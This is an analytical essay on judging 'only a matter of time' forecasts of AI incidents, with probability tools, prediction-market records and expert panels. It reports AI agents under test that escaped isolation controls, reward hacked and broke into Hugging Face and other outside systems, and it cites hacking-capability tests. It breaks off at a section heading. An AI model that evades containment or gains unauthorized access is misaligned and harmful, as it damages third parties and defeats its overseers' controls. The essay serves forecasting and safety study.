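# How to judge forecasts that specific AI incidents are only a matter of time

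## What "only a matter of time" claims

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human help) escaped from a closed test environment at OpenAI and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been measuring how well the agents could hack, with some of their usual safeguards off. It called this an "unprecedented" cyber incident (OpenAI, 2026).

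An Associated Press report carried by WTOP described a "told you so" moment for researchers who had warned about the technology for years and wanted its development to slow. In *The Hugging Face Incident*, published on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that nothing in the episode was conceptually new and that it had been "obviously about to happen". Six days later, in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, he called it "the world's most predictable thing".

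Others had the opposite reaction. Krishanu Borah (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Hugging Face Security Incident*, a Cloud Security Alliance article, that "nobody predicted this specific behavior, and nobody could have". Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of the outside investigators who had studied the attack, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it was "far more severe than I expected".

Both camps can be right, because they are judging different claims. When people say that an AI incident (an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts without authorization on real systems or people) is "only a matter of time", they may mean any of these:

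- an eventual claim: the event will happen some day, with no deadline;
- a dated forecast: a defined event has a stated probability of happening by a stated date;
- a prediction of one event: this actor will do this to this victim at about this time.

Alexander's verdict is a fair answer to whether something like this would happen eventually, and Borah's to whether anyone could have named the event in advance. A security chief setting next year's budget would want a dated forecast, which neither verdict addresses.

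The earlier warnings, at least as journalists remember them, were mostly claims about what would happen eventually. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), security experts had said for years that AI models "would one day be able to" carry out a sophisticated attack in many steps. That claim gives no date, and it is about an ability that a system may never use. The research group Epoch AI separated ability from action more carefully than most. Its *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the exact details "would have been hard to predict", but that expert assessments and tests of hacking skill had already led people to expect that frontier models, the most capable of their time, could carry out this kind of attack. It treated the fact that the models did so, merely to cheat on a test, as a separate and important matter.

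One person can hold both views. Borah said that nobody could have predicted the behaviour, but he also described it as "textbook reward hacking" (an AI system raising its score in a way its makers did not intend) and called the breach a preview of what is coming. Calling it a textbook case implies that somebody had already described that type of behaviour. He was therefore denying that anyone could have predicted the particular event while claiming that events of the broader class would eventually happen.

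### Levels of specificity

It helps to lay the possible claims out as steps from broad to narrow. For the July breach they might run as follows:

1. An AI system breaks into a computer that nobody told it to break into.
2. A laboratory's agents, while under test, hack an outside company that nobody told them to hack.
3. OpenAI's agents, while under test, hack Hugging Face in July 2026 without anyone having told them to.

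Each step keeps everything in the step above it and adds conditions. Any event that fits the narrowest description therefore fits the broader ones too, and plenty of events fit the broad description without fitting the narrow one. In the notation of probability,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The last factor cannot exceed 1, so adding condition B never raises the probability. A deadline is also a condition, so an incident cannot be more likely to happen by the end of July than by the end of the year, or by the end of the year than some day.

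Some invented numbers show how fast the probability drops. Suppose that on 1 January 2026 a forecaster gives the broad event a 90% chance of happening that year. If it happens, she thinks there is a 30% chance that at least one case will involve agents that a laboratory is testing and an outside company, which gives this type of event a 27% chance. Given one such case, she puts the chance that the laboratory is OpenAI at one in three, that the victim is Hugging Face at one in twenty, and that the month is July at one in twelve. The event that took place therefore had about one chance in 2,700. In August she could say, without contradiction, that she had thought something of the sort very likely and that she would never have predicted this particular event.

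The one in twenty is probably too low for anyone who had thought about the mechanism. According to OpenAI, the models inferred that Hugging Face might host material for ExploitGym, the hacking test they were taking. A forecaster who had asked where an agent trying to cheat would look for answers might have given Hugging Face a one in two chance, which would make the result about one in 270. Understanding how an incident would happen can make its details much easier to predict, but the odds of predicting them all can still be low.

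Any event is improbable if it is described in enough detail, so the long odds against an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face in July are not evidence that this type of incident was unforeseeable. But a correct broad warning doesn't count as a correct forecast of a more specific event. Someone who said in 2023 that AI systems would one day hack things was right, but had given Hugging Face no reason to tighten its security in July 2026.

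The list above could always continue to narrower events. Cotra already knew about the narrowest one listed when she began her investigation, because OpenAI had by then named itself, the victim and the models. She still lists five things she had badly wrong, including how many agents had worked together and what most of them were trying to do. A warning can be correct about the type of incident but give no idea of its scale, which may matter most to the people who have to prepare.

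A warning is fairly judged at the level of detail its maker gave beforehand. After an incident, people who claim credit for a warning tend to shift to whatever description matches what happened, while people who had dismissed the risk tend to shift to a description so exact that nobody could have met it.

### The hazard rate

Whether an eventual claim is true depends on how the risk changes over time, even though it looks like the safest of the three because it has no deadline. The standard measure of that risk is the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. Actuaries use it for deaths, and engineers use it for machine failures.

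Cut a stretch of time into many short slices. If the hazard rate is h, the chance of getting through a slice of length d without the event is about 1 − h × d. The chance of getting through the whole stretch is the product of all these factors, and as the slices get shorter that product approaches exp(−H), where H is the accumulated hazard: the hazard rate added up over the whole stretch, or the area under its curve. The event happens in all the remaining cases, so

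P(event by t) = 1 − exp(−H(t)).

With a constant hazard of 10% a year, H is 0.1 after one year and the formula gives a probability of 9.5%, or roughly 10%. After ten years H is 1 and the probability is 63%. This is less than the 100% you would get by adding the yearly risks, because some of the ten years' risk falls in cases where the event has already happened.

Now let the hazard start at 5% a year and grow smoothly so that it doubles every year. Over three years it accumulates to 0.05 × (2³ − 1) / ln 2, which is about 0.5, and the probability is about 40%. Had it stayed at 5%, the figure would be 14%. (If the hazard jumped once a year, from 5% to 10% to 20%, the answer would be 30%, so it matters how one reads "doubling".)

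In a final example, the hazard starts much higher, at 20% a year, but shrinks continuously at a rate of 0.5 a year, so it loses about 39% of its value every year. Over all future time, the hazard adds up to 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. The probability that the event ever happens is therefore 1 − exp(−0.4), or about 33%.

| Hazard rate | Within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
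| 10% a year, constant | 10% | 26% | 63% | 100% |
| 5% a year, constant | 5% | 14% | 39% | 100% |
| 5% a year at first, doubling yearly | 7% | 40% | nearly 100% | 100% |
| 20% a year at first, shrinking at a rate of 0.5 a year | 15% | 27% | 33% | 33% |

Of the four hazards, the shrinking one gives the highest probability of the event in the first year, yet it is the only one under which the event will probably never happen. Its probability of the event within three years is almost the same as that of the constant 10% hazard. Two people could therefore agree closely about the near future while one is certain that the event will eventually happen and the other thinks it probably never will, because they disagree about how the hazard changes later.

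An event is certain to happen some day only if the accumulated hazard, H, grows without limit. Even 95% confidence that it will happen implies that H will reach about 3, which would take thirty years at a steady 10% a year. The shrinking hazard never quite reaches zero, yet it leaves a 67% chance that the event never happens, so a risk that stays above zero isn't enough to make the event certain.

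A hazard that declines forever can still make an event certain to happen eventually, if it declines slowly enough that the accumulated hazard grows without limit. Suppose the hazard starts at 20% a year and falls in proportion to 1/(1 + t), with t in years. The probability of the event is 38% after ten years but takes about 3.2 million years to reach 95%, so the claim that it will eventually happen is true but useless.

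There are reasons to expect the hazard of AI incidents to rise as systems become more capable, more widely available and more heavily used. OpenAI expected such intrusions to become more common as models with greater hacking skill spread. Epoch AI pointed out that in July 2026 access programmes and built-in restrictions still kept the strongest hacking abilities from general use. It expected many more attacks of this grade if those abilities became widely available or if AI systems continued to act on their own.

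Defences lower the chance of an incident, and several critics of the "rogue AI" story say they were poor in this case. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said that very basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". Gulf News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* quoted Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, who called the security of the test environments extremely lax. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Cal Newport attributed to OpenAI the idea that such hacks are the inevitable result of AI becoming more powerful, and objected to it.

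If these critics are right, the hazard in July 2026 depended heavily on choices that a company can change, so the rate could fall. The evidence that it will fall is less encouraging. The Indian Express reported on an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had argued in 2025 that much would depend on the organizations that use AI. After the summer's incidents, they conceded that companies had applied basic controls less well than they had expected, and that agents had become better at exploiting weak environments. If defences halve the hazard every year while growing use and ability double it, the hazard stays the same.

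The hazard of a narrowly defined event can fall very quickly. The agents got out through an unknown flaw in third-party software, which OpenAI reported to the vendor for repair. OpenAI also deactivated and encrypted the unreleased prototype that had taken part. On 14 July it was perhaps reasonable to fear that this prototype would attack another company, but by the end of the month that hazard had collapsed. The hazard of some laboratory's agents attacking another company fell very little. Eventual claims therefore tend to be safer when they are broad, because a new system or flaw can replace the old one, and shakier the more they depend on one technology staying in use.

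### What makes the claim testable

Waiting cannot refute a claim that an incident will eventually happen, though the claim could come true at any time. If the incident has not happened after five years, or fifty, the person who made the claim can still say that it is coming, and logically this is correct. The claim can be proved false only if the incident becomes impossible, for instance because nobody runs that kind of system any more.

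The phrase also stays the same while the chance of the event changes. In the shrinking case, suppose five years pass without the event. The remaining hazard then adds up to about 0.03, so the chance that the event will ever happen has fallen from 33% at the start to 3%. A person who says "only a matter of time" in year five sounds as confident as they would have at the start.

This distorts people's records, because almost anyone who makes enough eventual claims can collect successes and no failures. If someone makes twenty such claims about unrelated incidents, each with a 33% chance of ever coming true, about six or seven will probably come true, and the person can cite each one as a success. The other thirteen or fourteen will never count as misses, because they have no deadline.

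A testable version of the claim needs a definition of the event, a deadline and a probability. Statements made after the breach usually lacked at least two of these. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that "we can expect more incidents of this type". In the WTOP report, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said that continuing on the current path would likely bring more autonomous cyberattacks, which gives a condition and a rough probability but no deadline. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of agents could take over the internet in six to twelve months, which gives a deadline but no probability more specific than "could".

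Marcus's sentence could become: "There is an 85% probability that, by 31 December 2027, a developer of AI models or a government agency will publicly confirm that an AI system gained unauthorized access to the production servers of an organization other than its developer, in an attack after July 2026 that no person had ordered." The 85% is only an illustration, but stating a probability lets readers count the outcome at the end of 2027 for or against the forecaster.

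Even this version needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the event has happened. OpenAI later reported that, in the same episode as the July breach, its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, without compromising the services themselves. The episode had five corporate victims if the rule counts any unauthorized access, but one if it counts only the compromise of a whole platform.

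Whether a forecast came true can also depend on which date counts. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were behind it. The answer to "Will a laboratory's agents hack an outside company by 18 July?" is yes if we go by the date of the attack, but no if we go by the date the public learned who did it.

Forecasters also need a rule for what counts as "unbidden". OpenAI's test told the models to pursue advanced exploitation, but nobody told them to attack Hugging Face. Marcus stressed that the system was following instructions and had not set itself a high-level goal, so a strict judge might not call the attack unbidden. Forecasters have to settle such points before the outcome is known, because afterwards everyone can see which reading favours them.

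### Terms for evidence and scores

A few more terms describe where a forecast's probability comes from and how to mark it afterwards. The numbers in the examples are invented.

A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened per unit of time or use. Four incidents in two years make a base rate of two a year. If that rate holds, the formula above gives a 63% chance of at least one more within six months.

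The reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses to calculate the base rate. If only one of those four incidents reached an outside company's production servers, a forecaster who counts only incidents of that kind gets a rate of half an incident a year and a 22% chance of one within six months. Both calculations are correct, but they rest on different judgments about which past cases resemble the predicted incident.

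A leading indicator is something measurable that changes before an incident and alters its probability. Suppose the share of simulated company networks that the best models can take over rises from 10% to 60% in a year. A forecaster who had put the yearly chance of a real break-in at 5% might then raise it to 15%. The measure counts as a leading indicator only if it changes early enough for someone to act and incidents do become more common after it rises.

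A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the forecaster's stated probabilities imply. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, about seventy of them happen. One event cannot show whether a person is calibrated, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about three times in ten.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a permanent 50% scores 0.25 every time. The squaring is there for a reason. If the true probability is p and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

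(q − p)² + p(1 − p),

which is lowest when q equals p. Forecasters who want a good score therefore do best by stating what they really believe.

A perfectly calibrated forecaster can have a worse Brier score than a less calibrated one. Suppose two events out of ten happen. A forecaster who gave 20% to all ten is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.16 on average. Another, who gave 80% to the two that happened and 5% to the other eight, scores a better 0.01 because she could tell the cases apart. A claim that an event will happen eventually cannot be scored fairly this way. Its outcome can be recorded as 1 but never as 0, so the average would include only the successes.

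The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the odds on the claim by this ratio gives the new odds. Suppose a warning sign appears 90% of the time before a real incident and 30% of the time otherwise. The ratio is 3, so seeing the sign raises the probability of an incident from 20% (odds of 1 to 4) to about 43% (odds of 3 to 4).

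Years without an incident can be evidence against a stated rate, even though they cannot refute a claim that the incident will happen eventually. Three such years have a probability of 22% if the hazard is 50% a year and 86% if it is 5% a year, so they favour the lower rate by about four to one.

The July breach is the opposite kind of evidence. Someone unsure whether the hazard was 1% or 50% a year should now strongly favor the higher rate, because an incident within the year is about forty times as probable under it. The breach is much weaker evidence about its own cause. Suppose it was 60% probable if Khlaaf is right about careless engineering, and 80% probable if capable agents can defeat even sound controls. The ratio between those explanations is then only about 1.3, so someone undecided between them before July should still be close to undecided.

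## What forecasters predicted before the 2026 incidents

Before 2026, some people put probabilities and dates on AI break-ins. Many of these forecasts come from Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the chances of defined events and the site combines their answers into a community forecast. Others come from Manifold, a market where traders buy and sell shares in an outcome, mostly with play money, so the price can serve as a probability. Researchers have also asked panels of experts how likely AI is to cause serious harm.

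### Two questions about break-ins

One of two Metaculus questions that come close to what happened in July 2026 asked whether an AI system would be reported before 2033 to have "independently gained unauthorized access to another computer system". Forecasters gave this a 91% chance in autumn 2024 and 95% by mid-October, according to the list of similar questions beside *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, a question by Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred. By April 2025, about 40 traders had put the same event at 88% in Manifold's *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*.

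The date question, Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025), was about an AI accessing systems "outside its designated environment" and had no deadline before 2050. In early July 2025, its 14 forecasters had a median of 10 July 2028, meaning they thought the event was as likely to happen before that day as after it. They gave it a one in four chance of happening before 30 January 2027. By 24 November 2025, there were 16 forecasters, and their median had moved later, to 20 November 2028, with quartiles of 8 April 2027 and January 2031.

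OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in mid-July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* reports that Anthropic then searched its own test records and found three cases in which its model Claude had got into outside organizations' production systems. Anadolu Agency reported that the misconfigured tests went back to April. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reported that Meta had also disclosed that its models had reached external networks during internal tests.

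If these events count, the forecasters who expected a break-in before 2033 were right with more than six years to spare. Those who answered the date question expected it too late, since it came about nine months before their lower quartile of April 2027. The error was not outrageous. If their 25% chance of a break-in between November 2025 and April 2027 is spread over those months as a constant hazard, it implies about a 12% chance by mid-July 2026, or 8% by mid-April.

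### Turning 95% into a date

To compare the two questions, one can convert the 91% and 95% into dates. If the hazard rate h stays constant for T years, the formula for the probability P of an event rearranges to

h = −ln(1 − P) / T.

The median then lies ln 2 / h years ahead. In mid-October 2024, 2033 was 8.2 years away. A 95% forecast on that day gives a hazard of h = 3.00 / 8.2, or about 37% a year, and a median 1.9 years ahead, in September 2026. The 91% forecast gives a hazard of 29% a year and a median in about February 2027.

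| Reading | Question | Forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2024 | 2033 question, Metaculus | 91% | February 2027 (converted) |
| October 2024 | 2033 question, Metaculus | 95% | September 2026 (converted) |
| April 2025 | 2033 question, Manifold | 88% | October 2027 (converted) |
| About June 2025 | 2033 question, Metaculus | 95% | March 2027 (converted) |
| About June 2025 | Date question, Metaculus | by date | June 2029 |
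| July 2025 | Date question, Metaculus | by date | July 2028 |
| November 2025 | Date question, Metaculus | by date | November 2028 |

On this conversion, forecasters on one website disagreed by roughly one and a half to two years about when to expect much the same event. The disagreement is clearest in the forecasts from about June 2025, because both appeared on the same page, Metaculus' *When will an agentized-LLM system like Auto-GPT be first reported* (2023). A reader of that page could have come away expecting a break-in in early 2027 or in mid-2029.

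Much of this gap comes from assuming a constant hazard. If the hazard instead doubles every two years, a 95% chance before 2033, stated in mid-June 2025, implies a median at the end of May 2029, about a week before the date question's 6 June. The fit is partly luck, but it shows that we can infer little about the earlier years from a probability for one distant deadline.

The November 2025 quartiles suggest that forecasters on the date question did expect the hazard to rise, though more gently. The quartiles imply a hazard of about 21% a year until April 2027, 25% from then until November 2028, and 32% from then until January 2031. Extending these rates to 2033 gives a probability of roughly 85%, compared with 95% on the other question. The two groups may therefore have disagreed less about the long run than the medians suggest.

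The wording explains some of the remaining difference. "Outside its designated environment" most naturally describes an AI system that escapes from somewhere people meant to keep it. The 2033 question would also seem to cover an agent in ordinary use that ends up in a stranger's server, which makes it broader and so likely to come true sooner. But it also requires somebody to report the event, which narrows it.

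The July 2026 break-in is only weak evidence that the forecasters on the 2033 question were better than those on the date question. Counting from 24 November 2025, the converted rates from the 2033 question give a 17% to 20% chance of a break-in by the middle of July, compared with 12% on the date question. The break-in was therefore at most 1.7 times as probable under the faster forecast.

A third forecast implied the highest risk of all, although its 5% looks cautious. In Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024), 29 forecasters, some of them possibly automated programs, gave a 5% chance that such a report would come before 2025. The question resolved No. It was open for a single day, from 9 to 10 December 2024, so the 5% covered only the last three weeks of the year. At the same rate, the chance over a full year would be 57%. The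 95% forecast for 2033 converts to about 2% for those three weeks. The forecasters probably hadn't worked this out and used 5% as a round number for "unlikely". It is easy to overstate small probabilities on short deadlines in this way.

### Forecasts of serious harm, and their scores

Forecasters also erred in the opposite direction. Auto-GPT, a program that became popular in spring 2023, let a language model set itself tasks and carry them out in a loop. Between 14 May and 10 June 2023, 43 people on Metaculus forecast when someone would first report that such a system had been "used to do significant real-world harm". Their median was 5 May 2024, less than a year away, and they put the chance of a first report after 13 January 2025 at only one in four.

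Around June 2025 the question was closed but not yet resolved. An early case might still qualify, since "significant" is open to interpretation. A strong candidate is the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 under the name GTG-1002, in which hackers it linked to the Chinese state used Claude to do most of the work. If that was the first case that counts, the median forecast was 18 months too early. Forecasters on one platform would then have expected people to use agents for harm sooner than they did, and agents to break out by themselves later than they did.

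Forecasters gave low near-term odds to events with larger losses. dschwarz and will_aldred's *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (2023) required a disaster widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025, and the final forecast from 84 forecasters was 0.5%. For Metaculus' *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023), the final forecast from 132 forecasters was 0.4%. Both questions resolved No.

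The question about a theft of intellectual property worth more than $10 million stood at 8% in early autumn 2024 and 5% in October, when it had 63 forecasters. The mean was then 10.1%, so a minority must have been much more worried than the median forecaster. Manifold's copy of the question, *Will a theft of >$10M of intellectual property be widely attributed*, resolved No. Its background text cites an estimate that thieves take between $2 trillion and $6 trillion of intellectual property a year. Ten million dollars is a tiny fraction of that, so the harder condition to meet was attribution, since enough people had to agree that an AI attack was responsible.

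The Brier scores for the resolved questions are very good:

| Event, all before 2025 | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent unauthorized access | 29 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Theft of intellectual property | 63 | 5% | No | 0.0025 |
| Infrastructure disaster | 84 | 0.5% | No | 0.000025 |
| Major cyberattack using language models | 132 | 0.4% | No | 0.000016 |

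The final forecasts of 0.5% and 0.4% also provide almost no evidence of skill. Someone who believed AI incidents never happen and always said 0% would have gotten a perfect score of zero. These forecasts were recorded at the end of the questions, when hardly any time remained for the event to happen. Forecasts from mid-2023 would be a fairer test.

Having more forecasters does little to show whether forecasts are well calibrated. Calibration depends on how often the predicted events happen, and each question has only one outcome however many people answer it. A larger crowd does make the community forecast steadier, but 14 people is too few even for that. Between about June and July 2025, the median on the date question jumped forward by eleven months. The four events in the table also shared a deadline and depended on some of the same things, above all how well AI systems could hack in 2024,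 so they amount to fewer than four independent tests.

Even if the four results were independent, they would be weak evidence that the forecasts were accurate. If the stated probabilities were correct, the chance of getting four Noes was 89%. If every true probability had been five times as high, the chance would still have been 54%. The results are therefore less than twice as likely under the stated probabilities as under the higher ones. Even a hundred unrelated events might not be enough. If forecasters gave each one a 5% chance, about five should happen if they are calibrated and about ten if the true chance is 10%, so a count of eight would be consistent with either. Manifold advertises that its forecasts fall on average within four percentage points of the true probability, but that claim covers politics, sports and everything else on the site. Accuracy about elections may not carry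 over to a kind of event with almost no history.

### What would count as "independently"

It is unclear whether Metaculus has accepted the July breach as settling either the 2033 question or the date question, so neither has an official score here. The date question looks easier to settle because OpenAI (2026) reported that its models "circumvented controls intended to isolate them from the internet", which means nearly the same as leaving a designated environment.

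The answer to the 2033 question depends on what "independently" means. The background text that Manifold copied from Metaculus explains it as "without human guidance". A strict judge could say that OpenAI guided its agents by giving them a hacking test and running them "with reduced cyber refusals" (the company's words, quoted in ITPro's *An unprecedented cyber incident*).

The case for Yes seems stronger. Nobody picked Hugging Face as a target or steered the attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion driven "end to end" by an autonomous agent system. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organization Apollo Research, told Scientific American that hacking another company was "definitely on the list of not okay" ways to do the task. According to the same background text, the question was meant to track actions that an AI system's creators might not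 have predicted and that people usually think wrong, and the July attack fits that purpose well.

Anthropic's three cases are less clear. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, Claude believed from what testers told it that it had no internet access, and the testers had set no limits on which systems it could enter. A model in that position might mistake a real company's server for part of the exercise. Its access would still be unauthorized, and no person would have directed it to that company, but such a mistake is a weaker example of independent action than an attack on a target the system knows is off limits.

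GTG-1002 shouldn't settle the 2033 question at all. People chose to spy and set Claude to work on it. State of AI, discussing who is responsible when a model carries out 90% of an operation, divided the blame among the state that directed it, the operators who got round the model's safeguards and the company whose servers ran it. Forecasters apparently did not think that the campaign had answered the date question either, since it was still open on 24 November 2025, after the disclosure, with a median three years away. (With so few forecasters, it is also possible that nobody had looked at it again.)

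A question about AI-run attacks that lacks the word "independently" can resolve the other way. On 8 November 2025, just before Anthropic's disclosure, three forecasters in Metaculus' *Will a large-scale cyberattack in which Generative AI plays* (2025) gave a 19% chance that AI would play "an important causal role" in a large-scale cyberattack by the end of the year. GTG-1002 surely meets the causal requirement, but whether it was large enough is a matter of judgment. The 19% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.66 if the campaign counts and 0.04 if no attack qualifies.

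Better criteria can remove some of this doubt. For a question about AI systems that copy themselves across the internet, Manifold reproduced a rule that the copying "must not rely on continued human control". The copying still counts if a victim clicks on a link, but not if an operator has to send a signal to keep the system spreading. Under a similar rule, the July attack would count as autonomous because it continued without anyone's help. GTG-1002 would not count if its operators had to approve the important steps.

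Precise criteria also exclude events that readers may care about, so a question that resolves No shows only that no event met every condition. Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* requires a deployed system, "not just a lab demo". OpenAI's agents hacked a real company, but they were under test, so a literal judge could rule them out. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's question about AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure before 1 July 2026 covered only 19 named countries. Poland was not among them, so an attack on its power grid would not have counted.

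Forecasters deserve some credit for sticking to their criteria, particularly when they could easily count a near miss as a success. State of AI predicted that a deepfake or an attack by AI agents would trigger an emergency debate at the United Nations or NATO. Anthropic's disclosure led to letters from Congress and briefings for agencies but no such debate, so State of AI graded its prediction "threshold not yet crossed".

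### Expert panels

The largest continuing survey of expert forecasts is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Every month for three years, it puts new questions to AI scientists, people in industry and policy researchers. It also asks members of the public and "superforecasters", who did unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found wide disagreement among experts around the median forecasts. About half of the variation in their forecasts came from differences between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty.

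LEAP's ninth round ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, ending a month before the Hugging Face attack. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), panelists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

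Experts and superforecasters also estimated that, if the event happens, there is a one in four chance that it happens by 2031 and an even chance by 2035. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives about 15% by 2031 and 31% by 2035, though multiplying medians is only a rough method. These figures are close to what a constant risk of 4% a year would give, so the median expert seems to expect neither a steep rise in the danger nor defences that make it fade.

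Other groups gave much higher figures. In autumn 2025, 41 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 40% chance that an AI malfunction would kill at least 1,000 people or do at least $200 billion of damage before 2032. Both thresholds are higher than LEAP's, yet the Metaculus forecasters thought the event more than twice as likely over about the same period.

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported on an even more pessimistic panel. The experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk for 2025 to 2030 in a Delphi study, in which participants answer in rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe if companies and organizations stayed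 on their current course. For 18 of the 24 risks, they put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more.

These estimates are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely within five years. The risks surely overlap, but even if they overlapped completely, the chance of at least one would still be 21.5%, which is above LEAP's 15% for an event that could involve as few as 50 deaths. The allowance for intangible harm may explain part of the difference. Asking about one risk at a time may also contribute, because it gives experts no occasion to notice the combined probability their answers imply.

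No incident has yet tested these panels' forecasts. The July breach killed nobody and caused far less than $100 billion in damage, so it neither confirms nor refutes the forecasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*, a survey of 111 national-security practitioners, reported urgent concern about catastrophic risks from AI, but concern without a date and a probability can't be tested.

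AI 2027, a project that imagined the near future of AI through a fictional company called OpenBrain, made a narrower forecast. In April 2025, its *Security Forecast* charted how likely OpenBrain's best internal models would be to succeed if they tried to subvert the company's systems or copy themselves out of its buildings. OpenAI's agents attacked OpenAI's internal networks more than once in 2026, as CBS News reported, so the forecasters had chosen the right type of event to worry about. But the chance of an incident also depends on how often AI systems make such attempts.

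One event has come close to fulfilling a LEAP forecast. In the ninth round, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models had already been released.

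The panel's cybercrime forecasts will also be hard to score, because each assumes a different pace of AI progress through 2030. Losses reported to the FBI came to nearly $21 billion in 2025. For 2026, the median expert predicted $25 billion if progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. The FBI will publish its 2026 total long before anyone can say which forecast applied.

The Forecasting Research Institute also corrected how its report *Introducing LEAP* presented one result. Readers had pointed out that the question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later judge the outcome, not how probable the outcome was. The two can differ because an expert can be sure that most colleagues will choose the middle option and still think another one fairly likely.

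The clearest evidence of the panel's accuracy concerns the abilities of AI systems. Murphy and colleagues found that most LEAP forecasts fell far short of the warnings from heads of AI companies. The Forecasting Research Institute itself concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent results on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If experts underestimate what AI systems can do, they may also underestimate harm, though that depends on how closely incidents follow ability.

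## What tests of hacking ability showed in advance

By June 2026, published tests had shown that the best AI models could carry out a long attack on a small computer network by themselves. Much of the evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government organisation that has tracked the hacking skills of AI models since 2023. Its results gave little reason to doubt that AI models were capable of a break-in, but it was much harder to tell from them when one would happen.

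### A 32-step attack

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026) describes a test called The Last Ones, which simulates an attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimated that they would take a human 20 hours. The model starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Its score is the number of steps it completes. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model learns whether it has finished the whole attack but gets no signal of partial progress.

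Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in three of its ten attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview had finished in six of ten attempts. By then, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the attack, in three of ten attempts.

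The rise from three completions to six could be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, the newer one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. The newer version also finished AISI's second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. That is better evidence of progress, because no model had finished it before.

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can do something, though, which may be what matters to an attacker. Two independent attempts, each with a 60% chance of success, have an 84% chance of producing at least one success. This assumes that a failed attempt has no consequences for the attacker, which is true on AISI's test network but often false elsewhere.

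The Last Ones leaves out the first part of a real attack, getting into the network, which other tests partly covered. On AISI's expert-level "capture the flag" challenges, where a model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. Epoch AI also pointed to ExploitBench, a test of attacks on web browsers, in which Mythos once built an attack that worked more reliably than the best earlier human attempts.

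In a June review of the public evidence, Epoch AI noted sceptics' argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch had led to no catastrophe. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected disaster as soon as such a model came out. But the lack of a catastrophe is weak evidence of what the model can do, since safeguards and access rules also affect whether anyone uses it to attack.

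### How fast the time horizon grew

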